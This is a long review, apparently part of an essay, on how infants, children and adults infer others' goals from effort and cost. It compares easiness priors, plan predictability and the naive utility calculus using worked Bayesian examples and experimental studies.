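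The direct comparison between the scenes matters more, because the scene without balls measures how much infants look at the nearer option simply because it is nearer. A clear preference in only one scene doesn't show that the two scenes differ. The infants varied so much that the true average for the doors alone could plausibly be from about 46% to 61%, which includes the figure for the balls. While the video was still playing, infants also looked more at the nearer option in both scenes, with Bayes factors in the thousands and no sign that the scenes differed.

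The researchers had planned to stop early if the Bayes factor for the direct comparison reached 10. It never did, so they continued until they had 48 usable data sets. They had registered both this analysis and a comparison with an even split in advance, and only the comparison with an even split supported their prediction.

Even a clear difference between the scenes would have another possible explanation. Infants may search for something the character could want, starting near the character, and stop at the first ball they find. They would then look more at the nearer ball without comparing the effort of reaching each one. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues propose a follow-up in which the nearest ball is not the easiest to reach. For example, a long wall could force a detour to the near ball but leave a clear path to the far one. Infants who compare effort should look at the far ball.

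### Whether two pigs are two goals

Identical objects are a sensible way to keep value constant, but they make it harder to distinguish path efficiency from goal choice. If the woman's goal is to get a pig, taking the easier one is the most efficient way to achieve it, and an observer with a uniform prior would expect this too. An easiness prior is needed only if "this pig" and "that pig" are separate goals.

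Scott and Baillargeon describe their result in terms of a single goal, saying that infants think the woman wants a pig and expect her to get one with as little effort as possible. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues treat the two balls as alternative goals. Looking times can't show which description is right, because both predict surprise at the choice that takes more effort. The same ambiguity arises when someone walks to the nearer of two identical coffee machines. An onlooker who expected this would not necessarily expect her to choose a nearby canteen over a distant library.

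The experiment with the apple comes closer to a choice between different goals, but the infants already knew which object the woman preferred, and they expected her to make a small extra effort for it. An easiness prior based only on effort would have favoured the pig, so the observer also needs to account for the woman's preference.

In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) found another case in which infants did not expect the least effort. They showed 14-month-olds two characters who could take one of two routes to the same pair of apples, so the choice was one of means. When each character had to clear its own block, infants looked longer if the characters took the route with the heavier blocks, which needed three pushes each instead of one. In a second study, the harder route had a single large block that the characters pushed together. Infants now looked longer when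 the characters took the easy route and worked separately.

Each study had 24 infants, and the scenes also differed in the number and size of the blocks, which may have affected how long infants looked. In a third study, both routes required cooperation and the difference in pushing was smaller, at three pushes against two. Infants showed no significant preference for the route with less pushing. If infants do expect people to prefer working together, counting pushes is not enough to predict which option they will find surprising.

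### How children and adults weigh danger

Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022), in *What Could Go Wrong*, showed still pictures of the trenches to 108 adults and 36 children aged six and seven. A character called Wendi could reach either of two identical objects by jumping a trench. One trench was always 4 units deep, and the other ranged from 1 to 7 units. Participants moved a slider between "definitely left" and "definitely right" to show which way they thought Wendi would go and how confident they were.

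Both groups expected Wendi to jump the shallower trench, and they were more confident when the difference was larger. For each extra unit of difference, adults moved the slider about 12 points further and children about 13. Unlike the Sokoban scale, this one had a midpoint, labelled "either direction". The steady rise in confidence suggests that participants were doing more than breaking a tie. But because the objects were identical, participants may have thought that Wendi had one goal and two ways to achieve it.

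The design could also help determine how steeply a prior should fall as cost rises. If depth is the only cost, the reciprocal formula gives the shallower trench a probability of 80% when the depths are 1 and 4, but only 64% when they are 4 and 7. The exponential formula gives the same probability for both pairs because the depths differ by three units in each. Gjata and colleagues' main analysis fits a single slope to all seven depths, so it would average out any such difference between pairs.

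In another task, participants learned how much Wendi liked an object, on a seven-point scale, and estimated the deepest trench she would jump to get it. For each extra point of liking, adults raised their estimate by about 12 points out of 100 and children by about 7. Both groups expected Wendi to avoid danger when the rewards were equal and to accept more danger for something she liked. A fixed preference for safe goals would explain only the first expectation.

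### When observers cannot foresee the plan

Adults may also expect others to pursue easy goals because it is easier to imagine how someone would reach them. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations with Plan Predictability*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) argue that observers consider only the few plans they can readily predict.

Nakahashi and Yamada give the example of a robot that has to collect three parts to make a key for either an orange door or a green one. It picks up parts along a route that would work for the orange door, but a shorter route would also have collected the orange parts. Full inverse planning counts the missed short cut as evidence for the green door. Nakahashi and Yamada say people often infer the orange door because they do not notice the short cut. In Baker's much simpler mazes, people did notice when the alien ignored a gap in the wall.

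To calculate the likelihood, their full inverse planning model adds up the possible plans for a goal:

P(actions | g) ∝ Σ P(actions | plan) × P(plan | g)

The alternative model replaces P(actions | plan) with P(plan | actions), the probability that the actor is following a particular plan given what the observer has seen. A plan scores higher when less of it remains. Both models use a uniform goal prior.

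The researchers tested the models with 47 adults in Japan, who watched an actor collect some of the parts for an object and rated how likely the actor was to be building each of four objects. There were several copies of each part, so the actor could build any object in more than one way. Across the nine scenes, the average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the predictability model and 0.77 with full inverse planning. Full inverse planning did worse when the actor had more kinds of part left to collect, which fits the idea that people cannot keep track of so many plans.

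Nakahashi and Yamada designed the scenes to make the two models favour different objects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary situations. Full inverse planning fitted some participants better than the predictability model did, and letting the strength of the bias vary from person to person improved the fit.

These results do not count against an easiness prior, because neither model had one. The predictability model may even contain something very similar to one. Suppose the actor's steps so far fit two objects equally well, and each object has one possible plan, with 4 steps left for one and 10 for the other. With a uniform prior, full inverse planning gives each object a probability of 50%. If β is 0.5, the predictability model gives the object with 4 steps left about 95%. The 95% figure comes from making the probabilities of the plans add up to one, as the definition requires, although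 the printed formula sums over action sequences instead.

In this simple case, the predictability model depends only on the effort still needed to reach each goal. It therefore behaves like the nearest-goal rule, which an exponential easiness prior can also produce. The formulas are hard to tell apart, but an easiness prior is about the effort the actor would have to make, while predictability is about what the observer can foresee.

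### When people recognise inefficient movements

Both of those accounts assume that observers recognise a goal by comparing behaviour with a plan for reaching it with little effort. Treger and Kaminka examined an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which this comparison worked poorly. The 30 participants had to watch a robot arm move towards one of two objects and press a key as soon as they knew which. Seven paths led to each object, ranging from a straight line to a wide curve.

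For each object, people responded fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other object. This was the straight path for one object but the most inefficient curve for the other. Treger and Kaminka simulated the paths and recorded when different algorithms identified the correct object. Three algorithms based on efficient planning, including Ramírez and Geffner's, accounted for 39% of the variation in people's response times, while a measure based on Dragan's detour formula accounted for 5%.

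The problem was in the likelihood. An easiness prior would not have helped, because the objects were equally far from the arm and the prior would have given each a probability of 50%.

Treger and Kaminka propose that participants learned the curved paths during the experiment. Everyone saw all 14 paths in random order, so they soon had inefficient examples to remember. The researchers wrote an algorithm that compares a movement with a library of known paths and uses efficiency when none is close. It accounted for 69% of the variation when its library contained every path, and 80% when the library left out the path being evaluated. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 14 paths to compare, and the researchers devised the algorithm after seeing that the other algorithms had failed.

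Memory could also produce what looks like an easiness prior. Someone who has often seen people go to the nearest shop may expect the next person to do the same, without considering effort. Scott and Baillargeon addressed a similar objection in their work with infants. The inefficient actions in earlier studies had usually been odd, such as jumping over nothing, so infants might have looked longer just because they rarely see such actions. The woman in Scott and Baillargeon's experiments therefore used only ordinary actions, such as pulling and lifting.

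### Efficient for whom

Adults also adjust their expectations to the person they are watching. In *Beyond rationality* (2020), Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger propose that people expect an actor to be efficient relative to how that actor usually moves. In their second experiment, participants described in their own words what an actor was doing. Whether they attributed a goal to extra movements depended on how efficient the movements were for that actor, not on the path's absolute efficiency.

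By contrast, the six-month-olds in Liu and Spelke's study expected an efficient jump even from an actor that had always jumped unnecessarily. The two findings are compatible because an obstacle was in that actor's way for the first time.

Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger studied how people interpret movements, not which goals they expect an actor to choose. But their idea could apply to an easiness prior if C(g) were calculated for the particular actor. A habit that raises C(g) by 20% for every goal would leave the reciprocal prior unchanged but make the exponential prior steeper. An injury that makes stairs painful could change which goal is easiest under either formula.

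### An experiment to separate the accounts

To tell these accounts apart, an experiment would have to vary the actor's effort separately from how easily the observer can work out the route. It would also need two different objects that the actor values equally. The experimenter could first show the actor choosing each object equally often when both were equally easy to reach. Observers would then use a slider with a neutral midpoint to predict her next choice before she moved.

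The table shows what each account predicts in three versions of this experiment. In the second, the actor has a map, so finding the way takes her no extra effort.

| What observers see | Easiness prior | Plan predictability | Memory of past movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes marked; one takes more effort | The easier goal | No preference | No preference |
| Routes take equal effort; one is hard for the observer to work out | No preference | The goal with the obvious route | No preference |
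| Both routes marked and equally easy; observers have often seen people take one of them | No preference | No preference | The goal on the familiar route |

These predictions follow from the ideas behind the accounts. In the first version, Nakahashi and Yamada's formula would still favour the easier goal, because it counts the remaining steps. If observers showed no preference in that version, that would be evidence against both the formula and an easiness prior.

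The experimenter could then repeat the first version with two actors. One object would be up a short flight of stairs and the other at the end of a longer, level corridor. One actor would carry nothing, and the other would push a pram. If observers base their expectations on each actor's effort, they should expect the first actor to take the stairs and the second to take the corridor. Observers whose prior depends only on path length should expect both actors to take the stairs.

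## What costly pursuit reveals about value

An observer can expect people to choose easy goals without having an easiness prior. The observer only needs to assume that people weigh what a goal is worth to them against the effort of reaching it, and so usually pick the easier of two goals they value about equally. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that people interpret each other this way from infancy. Their theory is about observers, not about how people really decide. This way of interpreting people could be useful even if nobody calculates utilities, just as most people's intuitions about physics help them catch a ball despite being too simple.

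The naive utility calculus adds a second unknown, the actor's reward. If someone passes up an easy goal to reach a hard one, an easiness prior treats her choice only as unusual, while under the naive utility calculus the choice also shows how much she wants the hard goal.

### Deriving an easiness prior

The utility of a plan is the reward at the end of it minus the cost of the actions along the way. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume that actors are Boltzmann-rational when they choose among plans. If each goal has one cheapest plan and the others hardly matter, the probability that an actor takes up goal g is

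P(g) = exp(β(R(g) − C(g))) / Σ exp(β(R(g′) − C(g′)))

where R(g) is the reward, C(g) is the cost of the cheapest plan, and the sum runs over all the goals g′ on the list.

Now suppose that every goal has the same reward, r. The factor exp(βr) then appears in every term above and below the line, so it cancels:

P(g) = exp(−βC(g)) / Σ exp(−βC(g′))

This is the exponential easiness prior.

The reciprocal prior fits the same scheme if effort grows more slowly than distance. Since 1/C equals exp(−ln C), it describes an actor with β = 1 for whom effort is the logarithm of path length, so each extra step adds less effort than the one before. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest the opposite for tiring walks, where the last steps take more effort than the first. An observer who agreed with them would penalise distant goals even more heavily than the exponential prior does.

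Including rewards also corrects an easiness prior's tendency to treat standing still as the best goal because it takes no effort. Standing still earns no reward either, so its utility is zero. A door that offers a reward of 8 and takes 5 units of effort has a utility of 3, which makes it about 20 times as likely as standing still when β is 1. If the reward were only 2, the actor would probably stand still.

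### Learning from a single choice

Suppose β is 1 and an actor can pursue goal A at a cost of 1 or goal B at a cost of 5. The observer knows the costs but not the rewards. Each reward is independently either 2 or 8, with equal probability, so there are four equally likely cases.

| Reward of A | Reward of B | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 0.982 |
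| 8 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | −3 | over 0.999 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 0.119 |

The average of the last column is 0.77, so before the actor has done anything, the observer expects A with a probability of 77%, even though nobody built in a preference for easy goals. The probability would be 98% if the observer were sure the rewards were equal. It is lower here because B is worth the extra effort in one case out of four.

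If the actor chooses B, the observer learns a great deal about what she values. The probabilities of that choice in the four cases are 0.018, 0.018, almost zero and 0.881, which add up to 0.917. The two cases in which B has the high reward contribute 0.899 of this total, so the probability that she values B highly rises from 50% to 98%. The probability that she values A highly falls to 2%.

If she chooses A, the observer learns much less. The probability that A has the high reward rises only to 64%, and the probability that B has it falls only to 36%, because she would probably have chosen A unless B was worth much more to her.

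A fixed easiness prior could also start by giving A 77%. After seeing the actor reach B, an observer with this prior knows that B was her goal, but the model has no variable for how much she wanted it. The next day, this observer again gives B 23%, while an observer who has updated the rewards gives it 85%. If B has meanwhile become as easy to reach as A, the fixed easiness prior gives each goal 50%, while the updated rewards give B 98%.

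Counting how often the actor has chosen each goal would help only partly. The count reflects both how much she likes a goal and how easy it has been to reach, so it can mislead the observer when the difficulty changes.

### Accepted and refused obstacles

An observer can learn as much from what an actor declines to do as from what she does. Suppose there is one goal, with a reward of either 2 or 8, and the actor can pursue it or stay where she is. The table gives the observer's probability that the reward is 8 after seeing her decision, with a prior of 50% and β = 1.

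| Cost of the goal | If she pursues it | If she stays put |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 47% |

We learn a lot about how much a person values a goal when they pursue a hard one or refuse an easy one. We learn little when they pursue an easy goal or refuse a hard one.

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of evidence in their 2017 study of 80 ten-month-old infants. In the first experiment, an animated main character could jump over a barrier to join one of two other characters. To join the first, it jumped a low barrier but turned back at a medium one. To join the second, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back at a high one. An observer who applies the naive utility calculus can conclude that the first character is worth more to the main character than a low jump but less than a medium one, while the second is worth more than a medium jump. The main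 character reached both equally often, so counting those occasions would not show which one it valued more.

The barriers then disappeared, and the main character stood midway between the other two. Infants looked longer when it went to the one it had made less effort to reach. The second experiment used ramps instead of barriers, and the third used gaps in the floor.

| Experiment | Infants | What made the goal costly | Seconds looking when it chose the one it had worked less for | Seconds looking when it chose the one it had worked more for |
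|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | Height of a barrier | 28.4 | 21.8 |
| 2 | 24 | Steepness of a ramp | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 32 | Width of a gap | 23.1 | 17.5 |

An easiness prior predicts no difference here, because both characters were equally easy to reach during the test. The results also do not depend on a single visible feature. The ramps were the same length, the jumps across the gaps were the same height, and the movements for the two characters lasted equally long in every experiment.

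The effects are modest. In the first experiment, the researchers predicted a difference but not its direction (p = 0.019). In the other two, they tested only for the direction they now expected (p = 0.015 and p = 0.018). The evidence is stronger when all 80 infants are combined.

Infants could also reach the right expectation in a simpler way. The character faced a medium obstacle on the way to each of the others, and crossed it for only one. An infant who compared only those two clips would know which of the others the character preferred, without comparing a low jump with a medium one. But this infant would still have to notice the size of the obstacle and treat it as relevant.

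*Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020), a summary of a doctoral dissertation, describes how the researchers removed parts of their model to test alternatives. One version used path length as the cost. Another used the number of times the character had chosen a goal as that goal's reward, and a third kept cost and reward apart. Only the complete model reproduced all the findings from this study and earlier ones. However, the findings are few, and other models might fit them too.

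We also don't know what the infants treated as a cost. They may have thought about the effort the character felt or the physical force it needed. In the third experiment, they had first watched a ball roll into each gap and shatter, so a wide gap may have seemed more dangerous as well as more tiring. Either way, infants of this age seem to use cost to judge what someone values, although results are inconsistent on which of two identical objects they expect someone to choose. Perhaps infants infer value from effort before they start to expect people to choose easy goals.

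Choosing something rare can reveal a preference, just as effort can. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point to research in which 20-month-olds watched someone take three toy frogs in a row from a box. The children inferred that the person preferred frogs when the box held mostly ducks, but not when it held mostly frogs. Someone with no preference would take whatever came to hand. Getting three frogs from a box of mostly ducks requires some searching, which suggests that the person finds frogs worth the effort.

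### Inferring preferences and abilities at five

Older children can answer questions, so it is easier to see what they infer. *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (Jara-Ettinger, 2015) reports four experiments with 96 children aged five and six. An earlier conference paper, *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2014), describes the procedures in more detail.

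In the first experiment, a puppet called Ernie could climb a short box easily and a tall one only with difficulty. When a banana and a slice of watermelon were both on the short box, Ernie always chose the banana. When the banana was on the tall box and the watermelon on the short one, he always chose the watermelon. He picked each treat in one of the two situations, so counting his choices would not show which he preferred. But 12 of 16 children said that Ernie liked the banana more.

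Children might have named the banana just because it was the treat that moved. In a control version, the treats lay on the table beside the boxes, so Ernie never had to climb. Seven of 16 children picked the treat that had moved, about what guessing would produce. But the study is small, and the difference between 12 and 7 is not statistically significant on its own (p ≈ 0.15, Fisher's exact test).

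In the second experiment, children knew the characters' preferences and had to infer the costs. Cookie Monster preferred cookies to crackers, and Grover liked both equally. Both characters took the cookie when both treats were on a short box, and both took the cracker when the cookie was on a tall one. The experimenter had told the children that one of the characters could not climb the tall box, and 12 of 16 children correctly picked Cookie Monster. With different treats and the roles reversed, 13 of 16 picked Grover.

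Neither puppet had tried to climb, so the children could not have seen either of them fail. The inference depends on what each puppet gave up. Grover had no reason to climb for a cookie because a cracker was just as good to him, whereas Cookie Monster did have a reason but still did not climb.

The numbers from the earlier example show how strong this evidence is. Cookie Monster's preferred treat has a reward of 8 and his other treat a reward of 2, while Grover's two treats have equal rewards. The extra effort of climbing the tall box instead of the short one subtracts 4 for a good climber and 10 for a bad one. With β at 1, Cookie Monster would choose the cracker 12% of the time if he climbs well and 98% of the time if he climbs badly. Grover would choose it at least 98% of the time either way. If the observer initially thinks either puppet is equally likely to be the bad climber, seeing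 both take the cracker raises the probability that it is Cookie Monster to 89%.

In the third experiment, children designed a test. They knew which of two treats a puppet preferred, and had to put one treat on a short box and the other on a tall box to find out whether the puppet could climb. Of the 16 children, 14 put the preferred treat on the tall box. If it had been on the short box, the puppet would have taken it whether or not it could climb, and the children would have learned nothing.

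### Kelley's augmentation principle

Social psychologists had described the same inference decades earlier, without equations. In 1971 Harold Kelley proposed the augmentation principle. If someone acts despite something that should have held them back, observers give more weight to whatever drove them to act. Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, quotes Kelley's reasoning that the driving cause "must have been effective, and potently so". In the naive utility calculus, the cost holds the actor back and the reward drives her, so an actor who chooses B at a cost of 5 probably expects a large reward.

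Kelley paired this with a discounting principle, under which observers give less weight to one possible cause when another already explains the behaviour well. Van Overwalle (2006), in *Discounting and Augmentation of Dispositional and Causal Attributions*, illustrates both with tennis. Observers give a player's talent less credit when she wins a doubles tournament with a champion as her partner, and more when her partner is a weak amateur. Choosing the easy goal A is like winning with the champion, because the goal's ease already explains the choice well.

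Experiments on Kelley's principles have given mixed results. In *When discounting fails*, Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) analysed the answers of 120 women at a university who watched a video of a man, Bob, insulting another member of a discussion group. Beforehand, some of them read descriptions suggesting that Bob was not aggressive, and that either most or all of the group disapproved of hostility. By Kelley's principle, viewers should have blamed Bob's nature more when disapproval was unanimous, because it should have held him back more, but they did not. On a scale from −11 to 11, the average influence they attributed to his nature was 7.4 under majority disapproval and 7.5 under unanimous disapproval when the description of him was mild, and 5.7 under both when it was stronger.

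The researchers suspected that viewers had fixed their opinion of Bob when they read about him. After a second experiment, in which each viewer learned about only one of the two causes, the researchers concluded that augmentation may occur only for causes that observers know nothing about. A Bayesian observer who was already certain of a reward would also leave their estimate of it unchanged. But a few words about Bob's hobbies and temperament hardly justify certainty, so the first result counts against the idea that people always make the full calculation.

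Anderson also notes in *Augmentation, single causation, discounting and minimum causation in attributions* that earlier findings were inconsistent. In Anderson's study, people were more certain about the cause of a behaviour when there was an opposing cause than when there was only one cause. This agrees with the worked example, where the observer is far more certain about the reward when someone pursues the harder goal than when they pursue the easier one.

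People may also take the principle too far. Klein found evidence that people expect a medicine to be especially effective against its target illness if it harms one of their other goals. Under the naive utility calculus, a drawback is evidence of value only when someone who knows about it chooses to accept it.

### When cost and reward explain the same choice

A choice depends only on R − C, so adding the same amount to a goal's reward and its cost does not change the choice. Observing more choices of the same kind therefore cannot show how large each one is. In the worked example, B has the same utility with a reward of 8 and a cost of 5 as with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues give the example of Sally, who jumps over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies, or she may find the wall so easy to jump that even a mediocre cookie is worth it.

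Costs vary from person to person, and observers often cannot see them. Suppose the observer of A and B thinks that B's cost is equally likely to be 5 or 1, while A's is still 1. Seeing the actor choose B raises the probability that she values it highly to 82%, compared with 98% when the observer knew that B's cost was 5. The inference is weaker because a low cost could also help explain her choice, and the probability that B's cost was 5 falls from 50% to 31%.

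Easy choices are ambiguous in another way. Liu describes someone who takes an apple within reach when a banana is across the room. She may like both equally, or she may prefer bananas but not enough to fetch one.

To separate cost from reward, an observer needs a situation in which only one of them varies. Ernie's first choice, with both treats on the short box, reveals his preference because the costs are equal. A choice between two routes to the same place reveals which route is less costly to the actor, because the reward is the same either way. In an example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, an actor crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and may collect packages on the way. From the path, their model infers both which terrain is easier to cross and which package is worth more. A conference paper also called *The naïve utility calculus* tested people on scenarios with several sources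 of cost and reward, and found that this kind of model matched their judgements better than simple goal inference did.

Even two-year-olds seem to take into account that the same task can be harder for some people than for others. In another experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, children of this age watched one puppet get a toy to play music on the first attempt, while another needed several attempts. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children preferred to play with the skilful puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer. The skilful puppet's refusal counted more against it because it could have helped with little effort.

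Inferring value from cost also assumes that the actor knew the costs and rewards when she chose, and this assumption can fail. If a woman walks sixty steps to a canteen that she thought was round the corner, her walk reveals little about how much she wanted lunch there. Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues, in *Beliefs about desires*, found that four- and five-year-olds expect people who know their options to make more stable choices, with better results, than people who are new to those options.

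The other assumption is that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding. This doesn't explain why a jogger runs three miles and ends up back at her own front door. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that observers assume by default that actions are costly, and look for rewards in the actions themselves when that explanation fails. Play is a common exception. *Exploratory play, rational action, and efficient search* reports that children aged four and five recognise play by its inefficiency, and argues that a defining feature of human play is taking on needless costs for arbitrary rewards. If a child climbs over three chairs to reach a sticker, an observer who always treated effort as a measure of reward would greatly overestimate how much she wants it.

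### When a fixed easiness prior is enough

A model that includes rewards has much more to learn. With ten goals and two possible levels for each reward, there are 1,024 combinations of rewards. If each cost can also take two levels, there are over a million combinations of rewards and costs. A single choice narrows these down only a little, so for a long time the conclusions depend on the observer's initial assumptions about rewards.

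That starting assumption has a large effect. If the rewards in the worked example could be 2 or 4 instead of 2 or 8, the observer would expect A with a probability of 96%, not 77%, because B would never be worth the extra cost. The preference for easy goals therefore weakens as rewards vary more relative to costs.

A fixed prior can reproduce this first prediction exactly. The observer sets P(g) to the average of the choice probabilities over the possible rewards, as in the worked example. If rewards affect only which goal the actor picks and not how she gets there, this prior also gives the right posterior for her current goal after every step. A fixed prior is therefore enough for a single episode, unless the observer also wants to infer what she values.

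Averaging in this way makes the prior less steep than the exponential one. Under the exponential prior, the canteen was about 22,000 times as likely as the library to be the goal of the woman in the corridor, and five steps towards the library only brought the odds back to even. If each place might have a reward of 2 or 8, the canteen starts out only about 220 times as likely, and the same five steps make the library 99% likely. Much of the trouble with the exponential prior comes from its hidden assumption that nobody ever has a special reason to go further.

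A fixed easiness prior is a reasonable approximation when the observer sees each actor only briefly, knows roughly how hard the goals are for her, and needs to know only what she is doing now. It is also reasonable over a longer period if the goals are about equally valuable to everyone, because there is then little to learn about rewards. It is a poor choice when the observer sees the same person again under different conditions, or when an assistant must learn what she would want if the assistant made everything easier.

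Both models can also go wrong from the start by assuming, as the worked example does, that a goal's reward is unrelated to its cost. If B's possible rewards were 6 and 12 instead of 2 and 8, the extra reward would exactly offset the extra cost, and the observer should expect A and B equally often. Outside the laboratory, people may well drop hard goals that aren't worth the effort before anyone sees them choosing. The remaining hard goals would then tend to be valuable, and an observer who knew only the costs would expect easy goals too often.

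## Whether people really pursue the easier goal

Onlookers can be wrong when they expect people to choose easy goals, so the right prior over goals depends on what a researcher wants to use it for. A psychologist who wants to predict what onlookers will guess needs a prior that matches their expectations, including the mistaken ones. If an engineer's program has to infer goals correctly, its prior should match how often people pursue each goal.

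The experiments on goal attribution bear directly only on the psychologist's problem. Sokoban participants' guesses before seeing any actions had no right answer, and infants' looking times show what infants expect, not what people do. A prior that matches onlookers' assumptions still has practical uses. Zhang suggests applying the easiness model to transparent planning, in which a machine picks actions that make its intentions clear to onlookers. Such a machine needs a model of what onlookers assume, even if those assumptions are wrong.

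### How often actors must choose the easy goal

An engineer can test a prior with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the actor's actual goal. Higher scores are better. With two goals, a uniform prior always scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. A prior of 0.75 on the easy goal scores ln 0.75, or −0.29, if the actor pursues the easy goal, and ln 0.25, or −1.39, if the actor pursues the hard one.

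Compared with the uniform prior, the easiness prior therefore gains 0.41 when the actor takes the easy goal and loses 0.69 when the actor takes the hard one. If q is the proportion of actors who take the easy goal, the easiness prior has the better average score only when

0.41 q > 0.69 (1 − q)

which means that q must be more than about 63%. If 55% of actors choose the easy goal, the prior leans the right way but still does worse than no preference at all. A stronger prior has to meet a higher standard.

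| Prior on the easy goal | Proportion of actors who must choose it for the prior to beat a uniform one |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 55% |
| 0.75 | 63% |
| 0.90 | 73% |
| Over 0.9999 (exponential, β = 1, ten steps' difference) | 93% |

The best prior probability for the easier goal is q, the rate at which people actually pursue it. An observer who only has to name one goal can use a less accurate prior, because naming the easier goal beats tossing a coin whenever q is above 50%, however strongly the prior favors that goal. But a program that acts on its confidence needs the probabilities to be about right.

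The value of q depends on how much harder one goal is than the other and what each is worth, so no single value holds for every pair of goals. The evidence can still show whether q tends to be high, and for whom.

### Choosing between easy and hard tasks

Laboratory studies of effort come close to measuring q when two goals are worth the same. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews this research. The "law of least work" holds that people and animals learn to avoid the more demanding of two options with similar rewards. Rats avoid the arm of a maze that takes more physical work, and people often accept a smaller reward to escape effort. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* reports that in past studies, participants chose the less effortful option on the vast majority of trials.

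That would easily pass the 63% test. But the experimenters kept the rewards equal or set them, and usually decided which option counted as easy. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* reports that people consider a brief task with a high risk of mistakes more effortful than a longer, easier one. A prior that measures ease by plan length could therefore favour the goal people avoid.

Difficulty also varies from person to person. In two experiments in *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants repeatedly chose between an easy task and a harder one. They strongly preferred the easy task overall, but some sometimes chose the harder one, especially when the possible reward rose. The researchers had suspected that some people find the supposedly harder task barely more difficult, and the difference in a person's speed on the two tasks helped predict their choices.

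Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, measured how much a reward that came with effort was worth to each person. They asked 91 people to choose between a mug worth 15 Polish złoty and a sum of money. The money took no effort, but the mug came with a climb of 45, 75, 115, 175 or 270 stairs. After each choice, the researchers adjusted the sum until the participant valued the two options about equally. Some participants only imagined the stairs and the mug. Others first climbed 270 steps on a stepping machine and knew they would receive the result of one of their choices, picked at random.

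More stairs made people less likely to choose the mug overall. Among those who had used the machine, more stairs lowered the mug's value if the climb lay ahead, but raised it if the researchers said that the participant had already earned the mug by climbing. Someone choosing a goal still has the work ahead of them, so the average result supports an easiness prior.

The average hides large differences between people. Even in the same situation, some valued the mug more as the effort increased, and others valued it most at a moderate level of effort. Marcowski and colleagues represent all these patterns with one formula:

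V = x × [1 + ω δ₁ E^γ₁ − (1 − ω) δ₂ E^γ₂]

Here x is the reward's value without any effort, and E is the effort. The δ₁ term is the value that effort adds, and the δ₂ term is the value it takes away. The weight ω sets the balance between them, while γ₁ and γ₂ determine how quickly each grows.

One set of constants they use as an illustration gives V = x(1 + 2E^1.5 − 1.5E³). As effort E rises from 0 to 1, the reward's value peaks at E = 0.76, 67% higher than with no effort, and then falls. A person like this would choose a moderately hard goal over an easy one. None of the easiness formulas can describe such a person, because they all give the highest probability to the goal that takes the least effort.

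A formula with five adjustable constants can fit many patterns, so the researchers fitted it to 70% of each person's choices and used it to predict the rest. It predicted those choices better than earlier models did. But participants always chose between one effortful option and free money, so the study didn't test how people choose between two goals that both require work.

Randez and Hélie (2025) did offer such a choice in *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*. Their 98 students practised three computer tasks, each in an easier and a harder version. One tested memory for a pattern of squares, another required quick key presses, and a hybrid task had students reproduce a pattern from memory. Each student then chose between two of the six versions 90 times.

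The researchers compared the choices with twelve possible patterns, and 50 students clearly fitted one of them. Of these, 21 fitted patterns based on how well they had done in practice, which included preferring the tasks they did worst as well as preferring the ones they did best. The other 29 ranked the three types of task in a consistent order regardless of their performance, so what the task involved mattered more to them than how hard it was.

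One student scored 45% on the hybrid task and chose it 38 times, scored 68% on the key-pressing task and chose it 22 times, and scored 73% on the memory task and chose it 12 times. A prior based on this student's accuracy would have ranked the student's preferences in exactly the reverse order. However, choosing a hard task meant fairly little extra work in this experiment, because students had to carry out only 13% of their choices.

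### Effort that people seek out

Inzlicht and colleagues argue that people value effort even though they also try to avoid it. They list twelve theories and effects in which effort makes something more attractive, but seven of these concern effort a person has already made. For example, people like furniture more after assembling it themselves. They might still have chosen a ready-made piece beforehand, so this is weak evidence against an easiness prior.

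Four of the twelve involve effort that is still to come. Many animals will work for food even when they could get the same food without working. Some people enjoy hard thinking and seek it out. Children, students and rats rewarded for effort on one task become more willing to make an effort on another. People also give more to a charity when the fundraising event is a five-mile run than when it is a picnic.

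The charity effect weakens when people can see an effortless way to raise money for the same cause, and they become less likely to take part in the effortful event. Effort can therefore make a goal more attractive when people consider it alone, but less attractive when they can see an easier way to get the same result. The second situation is closer to what an easiness prior has to predict, which is how people choose between goals.

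Learning and play are a stronger challenge to the assumption that people pursue easier goals, because the easier activity may not offer the same reward. Randez and Hélie describe theories in which people look for a level of difficulty that suits their ability, since they have no chance of succeeding at a task that is too hard and learn nothing from one that is too easy. Inzlicht and colleagues add that people sometimes choose a more effortful task to escape boredom. A chess player who always beats a beginner might well look for a stronger opponent, but probably not a grandmaster.

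An observer could allow for this with a prior that peaks at moderate difficulty. The peak would have to move as the actor improved, since a task that was once challenging may become boring. There is less experimental evidence for such a peak than for effort avoidance. Some of Marcowski's participants preferred a moderate climb, which fits the idea, but they were earning a mug, not learning or playing. The performance-based patterns in Randez and Hélie's study included preferences for the tasks people did best or worst, but none for tasks in between.

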